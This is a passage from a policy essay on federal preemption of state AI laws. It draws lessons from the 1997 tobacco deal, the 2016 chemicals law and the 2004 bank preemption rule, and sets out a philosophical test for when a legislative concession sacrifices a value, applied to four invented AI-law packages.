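If preemption begins when the president signs the bill but compensation depends on a later appropriation, Congress may never provide the money. The bill could instead delay preemption until the fund is open and the new rights are in force. People who stand to lose can best insist on this before the vote. The Institute for Law & AI expects that any new moratorium will need substantive federal AI policy alongside it to have a realistic chance of passing, so the bill's sponsors need support from people who would otherwise oppose it, but only until preemption becomes law.

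## What earlier bargains of this kind delivered

Anyone who asks the Illinois legislator to give up the hiring rule is offering her federal audits that don't exist yet. Three earlier American cases give some idea of what such promises deliver. In 1997 cigarette companies offered to accept federal regulation if Congress limited lawsuits against them, but Congress never enacted the deal. In 2016 Congress gave the federal chemicals regulator stronger powers and limited states' power to regulate chemicals. In 2004 a federal bank regulator exempted national banks from state laws on predatory loans and gave borrowers little in return.

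### The tobacco deal of 1997

Mississippi sued the cigarette companies in 1994 to recover what it had spent treating sick smokers, and by the end of 1997 another 40 states had sued. The companies had lost only one case in nearly 40 years, but whistleblowers and leaked documents had made trials much riskier for them. They negotiated in secret with several state attorneys general. On June 20, 1997, the two sides announced a $368.5 billion settlement, which Congress would have to enact.

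The public health terms called for smoking among young people to fall by 30 percent in five years, 50 percent in seven and 60 percent in ten (Education Week, 1997). The companies would owe $80 million a year for each percentage point they missed the targets by, although they could appeal if they persuaded the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that they had made a good-faith effort. In return, Congress would sharply limit smokers' ability to sue.

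The deal would also have settled the FDA's power over cigarettes, but how much of a gain that was depended on whether the agency already had that power. The FDA had claimed it, and the companies were challenging the claim in court. Critics quoted by Multinational Monitor thought the deal weakened authority the FDA already had. One term, which the Cato Institute's *Response to Supplementary Questions on the Global Tobacco Settlement* defended, would have required the agency to show that its rules wouldn't create a black market. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled, 5 to 4, that the FDA had no authority over cigarettes, so people who had treated that authority as enacted law in 1997 were wrong.

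### How the health groups split

Matthew Myers of the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids had taken part in the secret talks as an adviser to the attorneys general. He argued that the deal would change the industry in ways no court could order. His organization set up a coalition, ENACT, which included the American Cancer Society and the American Medical Association. ENACT promised to judge any bill by its overall effect on public health, which opponents took to mean it would accept limits on lawsuits.

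C. Everett Koop, a former surgeon general, and David Kessler, a former head of the FDA, led an advisory committee that found the deal far too weak. In February 1998 they wrote that they opposed "granting any concessions to the tobacco industry". More than 350 mostly local groups formed a rival coalition, Save Lives, Not Tobacco, which rejected any special legal protection for the companies. Its members were winning at the state and local level and feared that Congress would preempt those gains. They also asked which industry would demand the same protection next.

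The two camps were sometimes closer than this suggests. That same month Koop told the Los Angeles Times (1998) that "immunity" could mean anything from total protection to a narrow limit, and that he couldn't support or condemn a version before seeing its wording. Myers said he couldn't ignore a bill that might save millions of lives.

Bloch, Daynard and Roemer (1998) wrote the fullest contemporary history of the dispute. They mainly blame Congress and the industry for what happened next, but also the health groups' failure to agree on a strategy. They weren't neutral, since Michele Bloch helped run communications for Save Lives and Richard Daynard had represented plaintiffs against the companies.

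Senator John McCain's bill strengthened the deal's health measures and weakened its legal protections. It would have raised the cigarette tax by $1.10 a pack over five years and capped the industry's liability at $6.5 billion a year. His committee approved it 19 to 1, but the companies now opposed it and spent $40 million on advertising against it. On the Senate floor, opponents of immunity supported an amendment to remove the industry's protections, as did some senators who hoped the amendment would defeat the bill. In June 1998 the bill's supporters fell short of the 60 votes needed to end debate, and Republican leaders withdrew it.

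Michael Pertschuk, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, blamed his own side. According to Publishers Weekly, his book *Smoke in Their Eyes* concluded that leaders of the tobacco control movement dealt the bill the "killing blows" after the industry and its allies had damaged it. He has a point about the wasted effort, since the two coalitions spent much of the year fighting each other. But a united movement might well have lost too. The original deal had little open support in the Senate, where only 19 senators had voted against a nonbinding resolution opposing immunity earlier in 1998, and the companies would pay to defeat the version that could attract health groups.

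### What refusing the tobacco deal cost and gained

In November 1998 the tobacco companies settled with the remaining states for $206 billion. Together with the roughly $36 billion that Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota had already won, this came to about two-thirds of the money in the 1997 deal. The settlement had much weaker marketing restrictions than that deal and no penalties for missing youth smoking targets. Washington Monthly's *What Were They Smoking* (2001) called the reforms "relatively toothless" and criticized states for spending the money on potholes and budget gaps. CancerNetwork's *Activists Worry Tobacco Settlement Ceded Too Much* reported that even the head of the American Lung Association, which had opposed immunity, said the settlement gave the industry far too much.

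A settlement with the states could not give the FDA power over tobacco. Congress gave it that power in June 2009 through the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, eleven years after McCain's bill failed. The law gave the companies no immunity. It barred states from setting their own standards for what goes into a cigarette, but it let them restrict sales and did not change state product liability law. Philip Morris, the largest company, supported the law, but its main rivals did not.

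The people who held out for federal authority over tobacco without immunity for the companies eventually got it. They also kept the lawsuits, which had uses besides compensation. Minnesota's case forced the companies to open millions of internal documents to the public, and in 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had engaged in racketeering by deceiving the public for decades about smoking.

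The harm from holding out is harder to estimate. Bloch and her co-authors put deaths from tobacco at 440,000 a year. If federal authority had prevented 1 percent of those deaths during the eleven years of delay, it would have saved about 48,000 lives. The 1 percent is invented, and the true share for those years was probably lower, because most smokers who die from tobacco have smoked for decades.

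Youth smoking fell even without the deal. In the federal government's survey of high school students, the share who had smoked in the past month fell 45 percent, from about 36 percent in 1997 to 20 percent in 2007. The deal would have measured smoking differently, but on these figures the companies would have missed the ten-year target by 15 percentage points and owed $1.2 billion a year. Losing those payments, and the pressure they would have put on the companies, probably mattered more than the delay in FDA authority.

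Refusing the bargain looks defensible in hindsight, but anyone who refused because they expected a better law *soon* was badly mistaken. The legislator from Illinois would at least have the state frontier laws while she waited, but she would have no equivalent of the yearly count of smoking deaths to measure the harm caused by the delay.

The concession also differed, because smokers would have given up lawsuits over cigarettes in exchange for rules on the same product. A job applicant who loses the protection of the hiring rule would get audits aimed at pathogens and cyberattacks, which do nothing about her rejection. The tobacco case is closer to Anthropic's October draft, which would have taken away state courts' power to suspend a dangerous model in exchange for federal rules on the same danger.

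### The chemicals law of 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 was so weak that in 1991 a court threw out most of the federal ban on asbestos. Congress rewrote the act in June 2016 with support from both parties. The new law required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), for the first time, to evaluate the safety of chemicals already on the market, starting with the riskiest, and gave it more power to demand data from manufacturers. Michal Freedhoff, who helped negotiate the law, recalled that manufacturers accepted more federal oversight largely to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Holland & Knight's *Delays in EPA's Chemical Risk Analyses Invite State Regulations* (2026).

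The resulting preemption applies to one chemical at a time and depends on what EPA does:

| What EPA has done about a high-priority chemical | Can a state adopt a new restriction? |
|---|---|
| Not yet published the scope of its evaluation | Yes |
| Published the scope and begun evaluating | No, unless it gets a waiver |
| Missed the deadline for the evaluation | Yes |
| Found an unreasonable risk and started writing a rule | Yes, until the rule is final |
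| Found the chemical safe, or issued a final rule | No, unless it gets a waiver |

Even then, a state loses only the power to address the uses and dangers that EPA has considered. According to EPA's summary of the law, states also keep their powers over air, water and waste, and can enforce rules identical to the federal ones. EPA must grant a waiver to a state that meets certain conditions while an evaluation is under way, but it may refuse one after a final decision.

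Congress also let states keep enforcing restrictions in effect before April 22, 2016, according to J. J. Keller's *Preemption of state requirements and exemptions to preemption*. An earlier version of the bill would have protected only actions taken up to August 1, 2015, according to EDF. States can also take new action under any law that was in effect on August 31, 2003. This second exception may matter more, because it lets California keep adding chemicals to its 1986 warning law.

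Environmental groups disagreed about the bargain. The Environmental Defense Fund supported it as the best chance in decades to fix a broken law. The Environmental Working Group thought it still fell short. Many state-based groups worried about the pause on state action during evaluations, which can last around three years. In that time, a state would be unable to act on a chemical that EPA had already named as a priority, even though no federal rule yet protected anyone from it.

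EPA was slow. It chose the first ten chemicals for evaluation in 2016, including asbestos, methylene chloride (a paint stripper that had killed dozens of people) and the degreaser trichloroethylene, or TCE. In 2019 it banned the sale of methylene chloride paint strippers to consumers, relying on an assessment from before the reform. It issued its first rule based on one of the new evaluations in March 2024, nearly eight years after the law, banning the only type of asbestos still imported. By the end of that year EPA had issued final rules on five of the ten chemicals.

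Still, the 2016 law delivered some of what was promised. *House Majority Introduces Chemical Industry-Backed Bill to Weaken Federal Protections*, a January 2026 statement by Toxic-Free Future, a group that campaigns for stricter rules, credits the law with the restrictions on asbestos, methylene chloride and TCE. The group wants Congress to leave the law's protections in place.

Protections won under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) may not last. House Republicans released a draft in January 2026 that would roll back federal action on methylene chloride and TCE, according to Toxic-Free Future. *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (Marrapese, 2026) notes that the Senate draft that followed in February deals mainly with approvals of new chemicals. Industry is also unhappy with EPA's delays. A witness for the American Chemistry Council told the House that more than 80 percent of pending reviews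 of new chemicals had exceeded the 90-day legal limit, according to Mondaq's *House Subcommittee Holds Hearing On Legislation To Modernize TSCA*. In August, more than 30 scientists and health advocates were still urging the Senate not to weaken the law, SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026) reports.

EPA has also lost many of the people who do this work. Freedhoff, who ran its chemicals office under President Biden, told the Senate in March that about a quarter of the agency's staff had left within a year, according to National Law Review's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review*. By May, EPA had missed a deadline for more than a dozen chemicals, which reopened them to state regulation. Bloomberg Government's *Delays in EPA’s Chemical Risk Analyses Invite State Regulations* (2026) notes that few states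 have rules ready for those chemicals. Congress intended the states to regain this power, but they need scientists, money and willing legislatures to use it.

The chemicals law is a good guide to the FRONTIER Act but a poor one to a bill that voids hiring rules. States gave up some power over toxic chemicals in exchange for federal rules on toxic chemicals, which is like-for-like preemption. They didn't have to give up laws on workplace discrimination to get an asbestos ban. Chemicals also change more slowly than AI. An eight-year wait for a rule on asbestos is bad, but the rule still applies to the same mineral, whereas a rule on frontier models that took eight years would apply to systems its drafters had never seen.

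### The bank exemption of 2004

Subprime mortgages are loans to people with weak credit, usually at high interest rates. In 1999, states began restricting their most dangerous features, such as penalties for early repayment, which trap borrowers in bad loans, and balloon payments, which leave a large sum due at the end. Federal law covered so few loans that it left these features almost unrestricted. *Federal Preemption and Consumer Financial Protection* (Engel and McCoy, 2012) describes how lenders responded with a full-scale attack on the state and local laws.

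The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, sided with the banks. In August 2003 it declared that Georgia's law did not apply to one national bank, and in February 2004 it exempted all national banks and their mortgage subsidiaries from most state laws on mortgage credit. Independent mortgage companies still had to obey those laws.

The OCC's rule barred banks from lending on the value of a house without regard to whether the borrower could repay, and its examiners could order a bank to stop abusive practices. But the rule contained nothing like the states' specific limits on loan terms, and much of the other federal oversight consisted of nonbinding guidelines. Borrowers' advocates also had no part in the arrangement, so it was not a bargain in the sense used for AI bills. It is useful as a comparison because researchers could measure what happened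 when federal preemption removed a state protection.

*The Preemption Effect* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2010) studied about 1.1 million mortgages made between 2002 and 2006 to borrowers with weak credit or incomplete paperwork. A loan counted as in default if the borrower fell 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008. The study compared national banks' loans in states with strong lending laws with the same banks' loans in other states, before and after the exemption. It made the same comparison for independent mortgage companies, which the exemption didn't cover. Any change that affected both kinds of lender, such as a local housing slump, should largely cancel out.

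Before the exemption, the odds of default on a national bank's fixed-rate refinancing loan were 35 percent lower in states with strong laws than in other states, but afterward they were only 14 percent lower. Independent companies' loans also got worse, but by less. After allowing for that, the researchers estimated that the exemption raised the odds of default on the national banks' loans by 20 percent. If 12 in every 100 borrowers would otherwise have defaulted, an increase of that size would raise the number to about 14.

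The 2010 report found almost no effect for adjustable-rate refinancing loans and none for home purchases, which many state laws barely covered. Yet the abstract of the published version, *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2012), describes the results as most robust for adjustable-rate refinancing loans. Because the strongest effect moved from one type of loan to another between versions, the exact size of any one estimate deserves little trust. The data also left out every loan that ended before December 2006, including early foreclosures.

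*Partial deregulation and competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2019) reached a similar conclusion by looking at loan terms. It found that national banks in states with lending laws made significantly more loans with early-payment penalties after the exemption, compared with national banks in other states. An earlier draft, *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom* (2015), found that national banks were about 14 percent more likely than other lenders to include such a penalty, and attributed about 10 percent of the growth in predatory loan terms to the exemption's direct effect. Those figures may have changed before publication. The exemption made lending worse, but it was far from the main cause of the subprime boom.

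The researchers also found that where national banks had a large share of the market, competitors that still had to obey state law began to offer more loans with risky features the law didn't ban, such as delayed repayment of the amount borrowed. These lenders drew customers in with low introductory rates. In the 2015 draft, their loans became 3.5 percent more likely to default in the counties where they faced the most competition from national banks.

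Lenders could also change which rules applied to them. Ding and colleagues note that JPMorgan Chase and HSBC switched to national charters after the exemption, and national banks bought independent mortgage companies. According to the Center for Responsible Lending's *Allowing National Banks to Ignore State Lending Laws Encouraged Risky Lending*, national banks' share of subprime lending rose from 9 to 20 percent between 2004 and 2007 in states that had regulated them more strictly.

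AI companies might do something similar. The June 2026 draft would have exempted the development of models from state law, but not their use. If Congress passed such an exemption, a hiring software company would have a reason to train its own model and argue that any rule about bias was a rule about training. Employers that bought ordinary software and obeyed the Illinois rule would then compete with companies exempt from it.

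The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 curtailed the exemption, according to an abstract posted by Public Citizen, a consumer group. Congress acted faster than in the other two cases, but it took a financial crisis to bring about the change, and families who had lost their homes did not get them back. Defaults show up in lenders' records within a few years, whereas a biased rejection usually leaves no record that anyone collects. If Congress voided hiring rules and discrimination got worse, there might be no visible crisis to make it reconsider.

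### Timing, older state laws and enforcement

Borrowers lost state protection the day the OCC's rule took effect, before anything comparable had replaced it. The chemicals law does better than this at the end of the process, because a final federal rule is normally in place before states lose their power, but it does worse during the pause. Delaying preemption until each federal duty takes effect, which is the remedy for the FRONTIER Act's timing gap, would avoid both problems.

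Congress could also copy the chemicals law's missed-deadline rule. If Commerce hadn't licensed any assessors by a set date, Illinois could require its own audits again. The trigger has to be something a court can check easily, such as whether a license exists, because companies and states could argue for years over whether an agency was doing its job well. Even a good trigger wouldn't help if Commerce licensed a few assessors on time and then ignored their reports, so Illinois would need a second way to regain its audits, such as the right to apply for a waiver, with a court able to overrule a refusal.

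Preserving state laws enacted before a set date would be less useful for AI than for chemicals. A clause that preserved every frontier AI law enacted before 2027 would keep Illinois's SB 315, but that law might soon be out of date. A better clause would also preserve rules that state agencies write later under existing laws, much like the exception that lets California list new chemicals under an old statute. New York's new office could then update its reporting rules without asking Congress. Letting rules keep up with the models in this way would give developers less certainty.

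State enforcement can make up for some federal neglect. The OCC's exemption left borrowers in Georgia relying on a regulator funded by fees from national banks, which gave it a reason to please those banks. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could act if Commerce did not, but they could enforce only the federal duties, and Commerce would write much of the detail of those duties.

It matters how much Congress decides itself and how much it leaves to an agency. The 2009 tobacco law itself banned fruit and candy flavors in cigarettes, and the ban took effect three months later. The law also authorized the FDA to limit nicotine, but the agency did not formally propose a limit until January 2025. Congress can't ensure that a future commerce secretary will want to regulate AI companies, but it can define "loss of control", set the reporting deadline and fix the date of the first audit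 in the statute, leaving to Commerce only the questions that need an expert.

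## When a concession sacrifices a value

Opponents of the bill would tell the legislator from Illinois that voting for it sacrifices fairness in hiring. Its sponsors might answer that she would only be replacing one protection with another, delaying fairness for a few years, or accepting that a possible catastrophe matters more. Job applicants have a stake in who is right, because if Congress has sacrificed their interest, it still owes them something, even if passing the bill was the right choice. It owes them nothing more if it has replaced the hiring rule with something as good.

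### Replacing, postponing, outweighing and sacrificing

When a new law protects people as well as the old one did, legislators have changed only the means of serving a value. If Congress voided the hiring rule but enacted a nationwide ban on hiring software with discriminatory effects, and funded its enforcement, applicants would keep the same protection.

Officials postpone a value when they can't serve everything at once. Illinois might have enough statisticians this year to check only employers with more than 1,000 workers, and leave smaller ones until next year. In their 1978 book *Tragic Choices*, the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt separated the decision about how much of a scarce good to provide from the decision about who receives it. A hospital committee may have one dialysis machine for two patients, but someone decided earlier how many machines to buy. Kirkus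 Reviews noted at the time that most of the book's examples come from medical technology, where lives are often at stake.

Anyone who justifies a concession by citing scarcity should therefore be able to say what is scarce and who decided how much of it there would be. Money for statisticians may really be short, but leaving the hiring rule in force costs Congress nothing, so a lack of resources can't be the reason for voiding it. Votes for the audits may also be scarce, but only because some members withhold them.

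A legislature can also weigh a value and find that something else outweighs it. Suppose Illinois considered requiring employers to have a person reread every rejected application. Lawmakers might conclude that this would delay hiring by weeks and catch little that the existing rule misses. They would have taken fairness seriously, and an applicant who heard their reasons would have little to complain about.

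A concession *sacrifices* a value when the interest that value protects loses its legal protection, nothing of the same kind replaces that protection, and the people affected still have a justified complaint after hearing the reasons for the concession. This is a working definition, and there are simpler ones.

A law is a means of protecting an interest, and the interest may be just as safe without it, so a simpler definition that counted every repeal as a sacrifice would be too broad. If a state found that children ignore a chatbot's reminders to take a break, it could repeal the reminder rule without making any child less safe. An interest can also lose protection while the law stays the same. For example, the federal government has largely stopped bringing cases about unintended bias under civil rights law.

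A concession can sacrifice a value even if the overall decision is right and the legislator still cares about fairness. If only wrong decisions counted as sacrifices, an applicant who lost her legal claim would have to prove that the whole bill was a mistake before she could say that Congress had sacrificed her interest. A legislator's regret also doesn't restore any of the protection she lost.

### What a right choice can leave owing

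The requirement of a justified complaint comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, whose *Politics and Moral Character* contrasts two kinds of case. If a man breaks a routine promise to a friend in order to save a drowning child, he owes the friend an explanation, but the friend would be unreasonable to keep complaining after hearing it. Politicians often face a different kind of case, in which they lie, bully or let people down for good reasons, but the people they treat this way "can justly complain that they have been wronged". Williams calls what is left over a moral remainder. In practice, this is what is still owed to those who lose out, even when the choice that hurt them was right.

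He thought politics was especially likely to produce such remainders. Political reasons usually appeal to good consequences, and more is lost when consequences override a right than when one consequence overrides another. Politicians also pursue very large possible benefits, so even a small probability can seem to justify a great deal. Victims may then find that someone violated their rights "for the sake of an outside chance". An applicant who gives up a legal claim so that the yearly risk of a catastrophe falls by 1 in 2,000 fits this description closely.

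Not everyone who loses in politics has a justified complaint. Williams accepts that people who enter politics should expect some rough treatment. A trade association that spends a year lobbying for preemption and loses it in the final draft can't claim that Congress wronged it. The applicant, however, never took part in the bargaining, and she lost a legal claim to fair treatment mainly for other people's benefit. She would still have a complaint even if the parties in Congress agreed to the trade. *Tragic Incommensurability and Legal Judgment* argues that procedures meant to produce consensus can't wholly neutralize conflicts of this kind.

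Fives (2024) objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that lost. A driver's reason to take the scenic route, for example, gives her nothing to regret once she hears that the road is closed. In the hiring case, the further step could be that the losing reason was a particular person's claim. That person is still affected after the vote, because she has lost a protection she had.

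Philosophers also disagree about whether the person who made the choice has done wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* describes an army medic who must amputate a soldier's leg without enough anesthetic. She will feel intense regret, but she has done nothing wrong, so regret alone doesn't show wrongdoing. The definition of sacrifice can leave this dispute open. W. D. Ross, a philosopher who thought that one duty can override another, held that someone who breaks a minor promise in order to help a person in need should still make it up to the person he let down. A legislator can likewise owe applicants something without having voted wrongly.

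She may also still have a duty to act for them. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, explains Williams's view that moral conflicts come from the facts, not from logic. Suppose Mary has promised to meet one friend at the airport at seven and another at the gym at seven. She ought to keep each promise but can't keep both. Beirlaen adds that if the airport meeting moves to ten, she ought to keep both. Federal audits and the hiring rule conflict in the same way, because audits don't require biased hiring and only the votes in Congress prevent having both. If those votes change next year, the legislator should try to restore the rule.

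Party leaders who put the two provisions in one bill have less excuse than she does. Some philosophers treat dilemmas that people create through their own wrongdoing differently from those that arise through no fault of their own. Tying two provisions together isn't always wrong, but leaders who do it can't then describe the choice between them as an unfortunate fact.

### Comparing things that have no common unit

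Nobody has a unit that measures both equal treatment and safety from pathogens, but this doesn't show that trading one for the other is irrational, as people sometimes infer. Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, distinguishes incommensurable things, which no common unit measures, from incomparable things, which can't be compared at all. Justice and mercy may have no common unit, yet a fair system of punishment plainly does more for a state's political legitimacy than a parking attendant's decision to let one driver off.

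Such a comparison needs what Chang calls a covering consideration, the respect in which one thing is better than another. In the parking example, it was political legitimacy. The legislator may judge that the audits are better at saving lives and the hiring rule is better at securing equal treatment. To compare them overall, she has to specify the respect in which she is comparing them, such as how just they would make the law. Chang points out that two policies before Congress may be comparable in that respect even if the values behind them are not. So the legislator can ask whether these particular audits are worth giving up this particular hiring rule without ranking safety and equality in general.

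The answer may still be unclear. The philosopher Joseph Raz used "incommensurable" more strictly, for cases in which neither option is better and they aren't equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives his example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinetist. If the careers were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. The legislator can run the same test. If she can't rank the audits and the hiring rule, and still can't when the audit office gets an extra $1 million a year, she didn't think they were equal.

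Chang (2002) argues in *The possibility of parity* that such options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. She compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo by imagining a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. We can compare Mozart with the last sculptor, and one small step shouldn't make a comparison impossible, so we can compare him with Michelangelo too. The audits could likewise be weakened a little at a time until an auditor checked only that a company had published a document. The hiring rule is clearly worth more than that, so if Chang is right, it is also comparable with the strong audits.

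Other philosophers, including John Broome, think these cases are merely vague, because "better than" has borderline cases just as "bald" does. On either view, a large improvement can settle a close choice, but a small one may not. A legislator who finds the package and existing law on a par may reasonably vote either way, but she shouldn't claim that a slightly positive break-even calculation settled the matter.

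People who bargain repeatedly also face a risk when their options are on a par. Suppose a legislator trades the hiring rule for federal audits in 2027. In 2029 she trades the audits for a slightly weaker hiring rule, and in 2031 she trades that for slightly weaker audits. Each exchange could look reasonable, but she ends up with worse audits than she had in 2027. Chang argues that when the reasons on each side don't settle a choice, people can commit themselves to an option, and that the commitment gives them a new reason to stick with it. A legislator who did this would defend what she obtained instead of reopening the bargain whenever someone offered something comparable.

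Raz also thought that some goods depend on people refusing to exchange them. Someone offered a large sum to leave a spouse for a month will usually be indignant, and Raz held that a person who would treat the offer as an ordinary exchange isn't capable of that kind of companionship. One could similarly argue that a legislature that would exchange equal treatment for something else no longer regards it as a civil right. According to the encyclopedia, Chang objects in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability* that Raz's account makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. The argument about civil rights also proves too much in the hiring case, because Congress caps the damages that many victims of employment discrimination can win, and the right not to suffer discrimination has survived that compromise.

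None of this determines whether a concession is a sacrifice. James Griffin, another philosopher of value, pointed out that a loss can be irreplaceable even when the better option is obvious. Someone who prefers vanilla ice cream may choose two scoops of it over one of chocolate and still miss the chocolate. The definition requires only that nothing of the same kind replace the protection. Even if the legislator could put a dollar figure on everything and the package was worth far more, the audits wouldn't give an older applicant fair consideration.

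### "Temporary" and "strategic" concessions

Suspending the hiring rule can harm a person for much longer than the suspension lasts, even if a sponsor calls the loss temporary. A 58-year-old who can't find work during a three-year suspension may never return to her profession.

Temporary measures can also become permanent. In 1998 Congress passed a three-year ban on new state taxes on internet access, then extended it several times and made it permanent in 2016. A suspended protection is more likely to return if the law restores it automatically on a fixed date than if Congress has to vote again.

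Calling a concession "strategic" describes the motive for it. Williams distinguishes political acts that directly serve a worthy project from those meant to preempt opposition or keep an opportunity open. A legislator who gives up the hiring rule to get audits in the same bill can tell applicants what she got for it, which she can't do if she gave it up in the hope that staying on good terms with a committee chair would bring something later. The more remote the benefit, the harder it is to answer the applicants' complaint. Anyone who calls a concession strategic should be willing to say what it is supposed to produce and by what date, so that others can tell if it has failed.

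### Five questions to ask about a concession

The definition is easier to apply as a set of questions:

1. Is there a substitute? It has to protect the same people from the same harm, and take effect when the old protection ends.
2. Is the loss reversible? Congress may be able to restore a law without being able to undo what happened to people in the meantime.
3. Does anyone fall below a minimum of protection? A reasonable minimum is a practical legal way to prevent a serious harm, or to get a remedy where a remedy is possible.
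4. Does anyone compensate the losers?
5. Does the bargainer still act for the value afterwards?

A concession is not a sacrifice if there is a full substitute for what is given up. Without one, what matters most is whether people stay above the minimum. Those who do may still lose something, but good reasons can answer their complaint, especially if they are also compensated. If people fall below the minimum, they still have a complaint however good the reasons are, and money answers it only where money can repair the harm. The philosopher Lisa Tessman similarly distinguishes moral requirements that some other good can make up for from those whose violation imposes a loss no one should have to bear.

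How serious a sacrifice is depends partly on whether it can be reversed and on what the legislator does afterward. Nobody can observe her later conduct before the vote, but she can show some commitment in advance by introducing a bill to restore the protection or by securing money for lawsuits under the laws that remain. Williams gives a reason to care about her attitude as well. He thought that only politicians who are reluctant to do something disagreeable when it is necessary have "much chance of not doing it when it is not necessary". A legislator who gave up the hiring rule without reluctance may also give up the chatbot rule when she doesn't need to.

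### Four invented packages

Package A replaces state frontier laws with federal duties to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and hire outside auditors. These duties are at least as strict as the strictest state versions, and each state duty ends only when its federal counterpart takes effect. Package B permanently voids state laws on biased hiring software in return for yearly audits of frontier developers. Package C suspends for three years all state duties on chatbots used by children, in return for the same audits. Package D bars people harmed by a frontier model from suing its developer, and creates a federal safety regulator that can inspect models and order companies to withdraw them. The sponsors of B, C and D have promised nothing further to the people who lose protection.

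| | A: state frontier laws | B: hiring bias | C: children's chatbots | D: victims' lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute? | Yes | No | Not during the delay | For prevention, not for payment |
| Reversible? | Yes, by Congress | The law is; lost careers may not be | The law is; deaths are not | Perhaps not for past victims |
| Anyone below the minimum? | No | Some older applicants | Some children | Injured people and bereaved families |
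| Compensation? | Not needed | None | None | None |
| Later action for the value? | Enforcing the federal duties | None promised | Automatic return after three years | Only through the regulator |
| Verdict | Replacement | Sacrifice | Sacrifice for some children, postponement for others | Sacrifice |

Package A sacrifices no protection against catastrophic risk. People who think states should be able to strengthen their own safety laws may still object because A removes that power, but their objection would be about local self-government, which is a different value. Package A would sacrifice protection against catastrophic risk if Congress later repealed the federal duties but kept the ban on state laws. A clause ending the ban whenever a federal duty lapses would prevent that.

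Package B is a sacrifice mainly because of its effect on older applicants. In Illinois they can't use the federal age law to challenge unintended bias, and frontier audits wouldn't address it. They would still have the state's general ban on age discrimination, so someone who thinks that ban works well enough could reasonably say these applicants stay above the minimum. People who don't regard an unintended difference between age groups as discrimination will see even less loss.

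The sponsors could change the verdict on B by closing that gap in the federal age law and paying for the statisticians applicants would need. Without those changes, the legislator might still be right to vote for B if the audits would greatly reduce the danger. She should then describe her vote as a sacrifice and accept an obligation to pursue those changes later.

Package C affects children differently by age. Everyone who is 15, 16 or 17 when the suspension begins will be an adult by the time it ends, so the duties will never again protect them as children. For a seven-year-old who doesn't yet use chatbots, the package probably does little more than postpone protection. Teenagers at risk of suicide lose the most. Their parents could still sue for negligence, but a lawsuit after a death doesn't meet a minimum standard that requires prevention.

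Reasonable people could disagree about C if companies needed the time. Suppose a state required chatbots to recognize minors without collecting identity documents, and no reliable method existed yet. Delaying that duty would be a postponement under scarcity. But the lack of a method wouldn't justify suspending the duty to have a protocol for suicidal users, which companies in California already meet. A version of C that kept such protocols in force and delayed only the duties companies can't yet carry out would not be a sacrifice.

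Package D is the hardest to judge because lawsuits compensate victims, give companies a reason to be careful, and force them to hand over documents. A good regulator could do the last two at least as well, and might prevent injuries that a lawsuit could only pay for afterwards. But it wouldn't compensate a family whose house burned down after a model attacked the power grid, and under D as written, that family would get nothing from the company that built the model.

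American states have made a better version of this bargain. Starting in the 1910s, they took away most injured workers' right to sue their employers and gave them payments that didn't require proof of fault. If D included a fund for such payments, paid for by developers, it would mostly replace one protection with another. Some people would still call it a sacrifice, because they think a victim should be able to make a company answer for its conduct in public. Others would gladly accept a quick payment instead of years in court. The size of the payments would matter, since a fund that paid a tenth of what juries award would not really replace the lost protection.

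### Whether every budget would be a sacrifice

Every budget leaves some worthy cause with less than it could have had. If Illinois spends money on snowplows, it can't spend that money investigating hiring software. A definition of sacrifice that included this would be useless, because legislators would be sacrificing something every time they voted.

Most budgets don't meet the definition of a sacrifice, because they change how much protection people get without removing it. Suppose the state can investigate 200 of the 1,000 complaints it receives about hiring software each year. It starts with the most serious and chooses among the rest by lot. The 800 people whose complaints it doesn't investigate have lost out, but the state can justify this to them in terms they should accept, because each had a fair chance of an investigation and can still sue. If the state decided never to investigate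 complaints about age discrimination, older applicants would lose that protection as a group, and the same budget would look much more like a sacrifice.

Some budget decisions do sacrifice a value. If a state passes a law on children's chatbots, makes its attorney general the only enforcer and gives the office no staff to enforce it, the law protects children in name only. In Calabresi and Bobbitt's medical cases, too, a decision about money could determine which patients lived. A definition of sacrifice should include such decisions even though they appear in a budget.

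### Whether consequentialists need the idea

Consequentialists judge a choice by its results. They can say that the calculation already includes the harm to applicants, along with the benefit of the audits and the effect on public trust. On this view, Congress should pass the package if the total favors it, and calling the result a sacrifice only adds a reason to feel bad.

Much of what the five questions do should appeal to consequentialists anyway. A total can hide that a few people bear most of the losses, and asking about substitutes and compensation may lead to a version of the package with better results. Many consequentialists also accept that people make better decisions if they have firm habits, such as reluctance to take away someone's rights. Williams replied that consequentialists can't explain why reluctance would be *correct* when the disagreeable act is necessary, because they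 have no concept of a moral cost separate from the other losses in the total. But a consequentialist can say that a habit doesn't have to be correct every time to be worth having, just as it is sensible for a driver to always slow down at a blind corner even though the road is usually clear.

Consequentialists and people who accept the idea of a moral remainder can disagree when compensating those who lose from a concession would do less good than spending the money another way. Suppose Congress passes package B, for good reasons, and later has $20 million to spend. It could compensate applicants who lost jobs because of biased software, or it could buy vaccines that would do somewhat more good for other people. Assume that its choice won't affect anyone's trust in Congress or any future bargain. A consequentialist would buy the vaccines. Someone who accepts a moral remainder could answer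 that Congress took something from the applicants and should pay what it owes them before spending the money on a slightly better cause.

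## Concessions to refuse at any price, and who may agree to the rest

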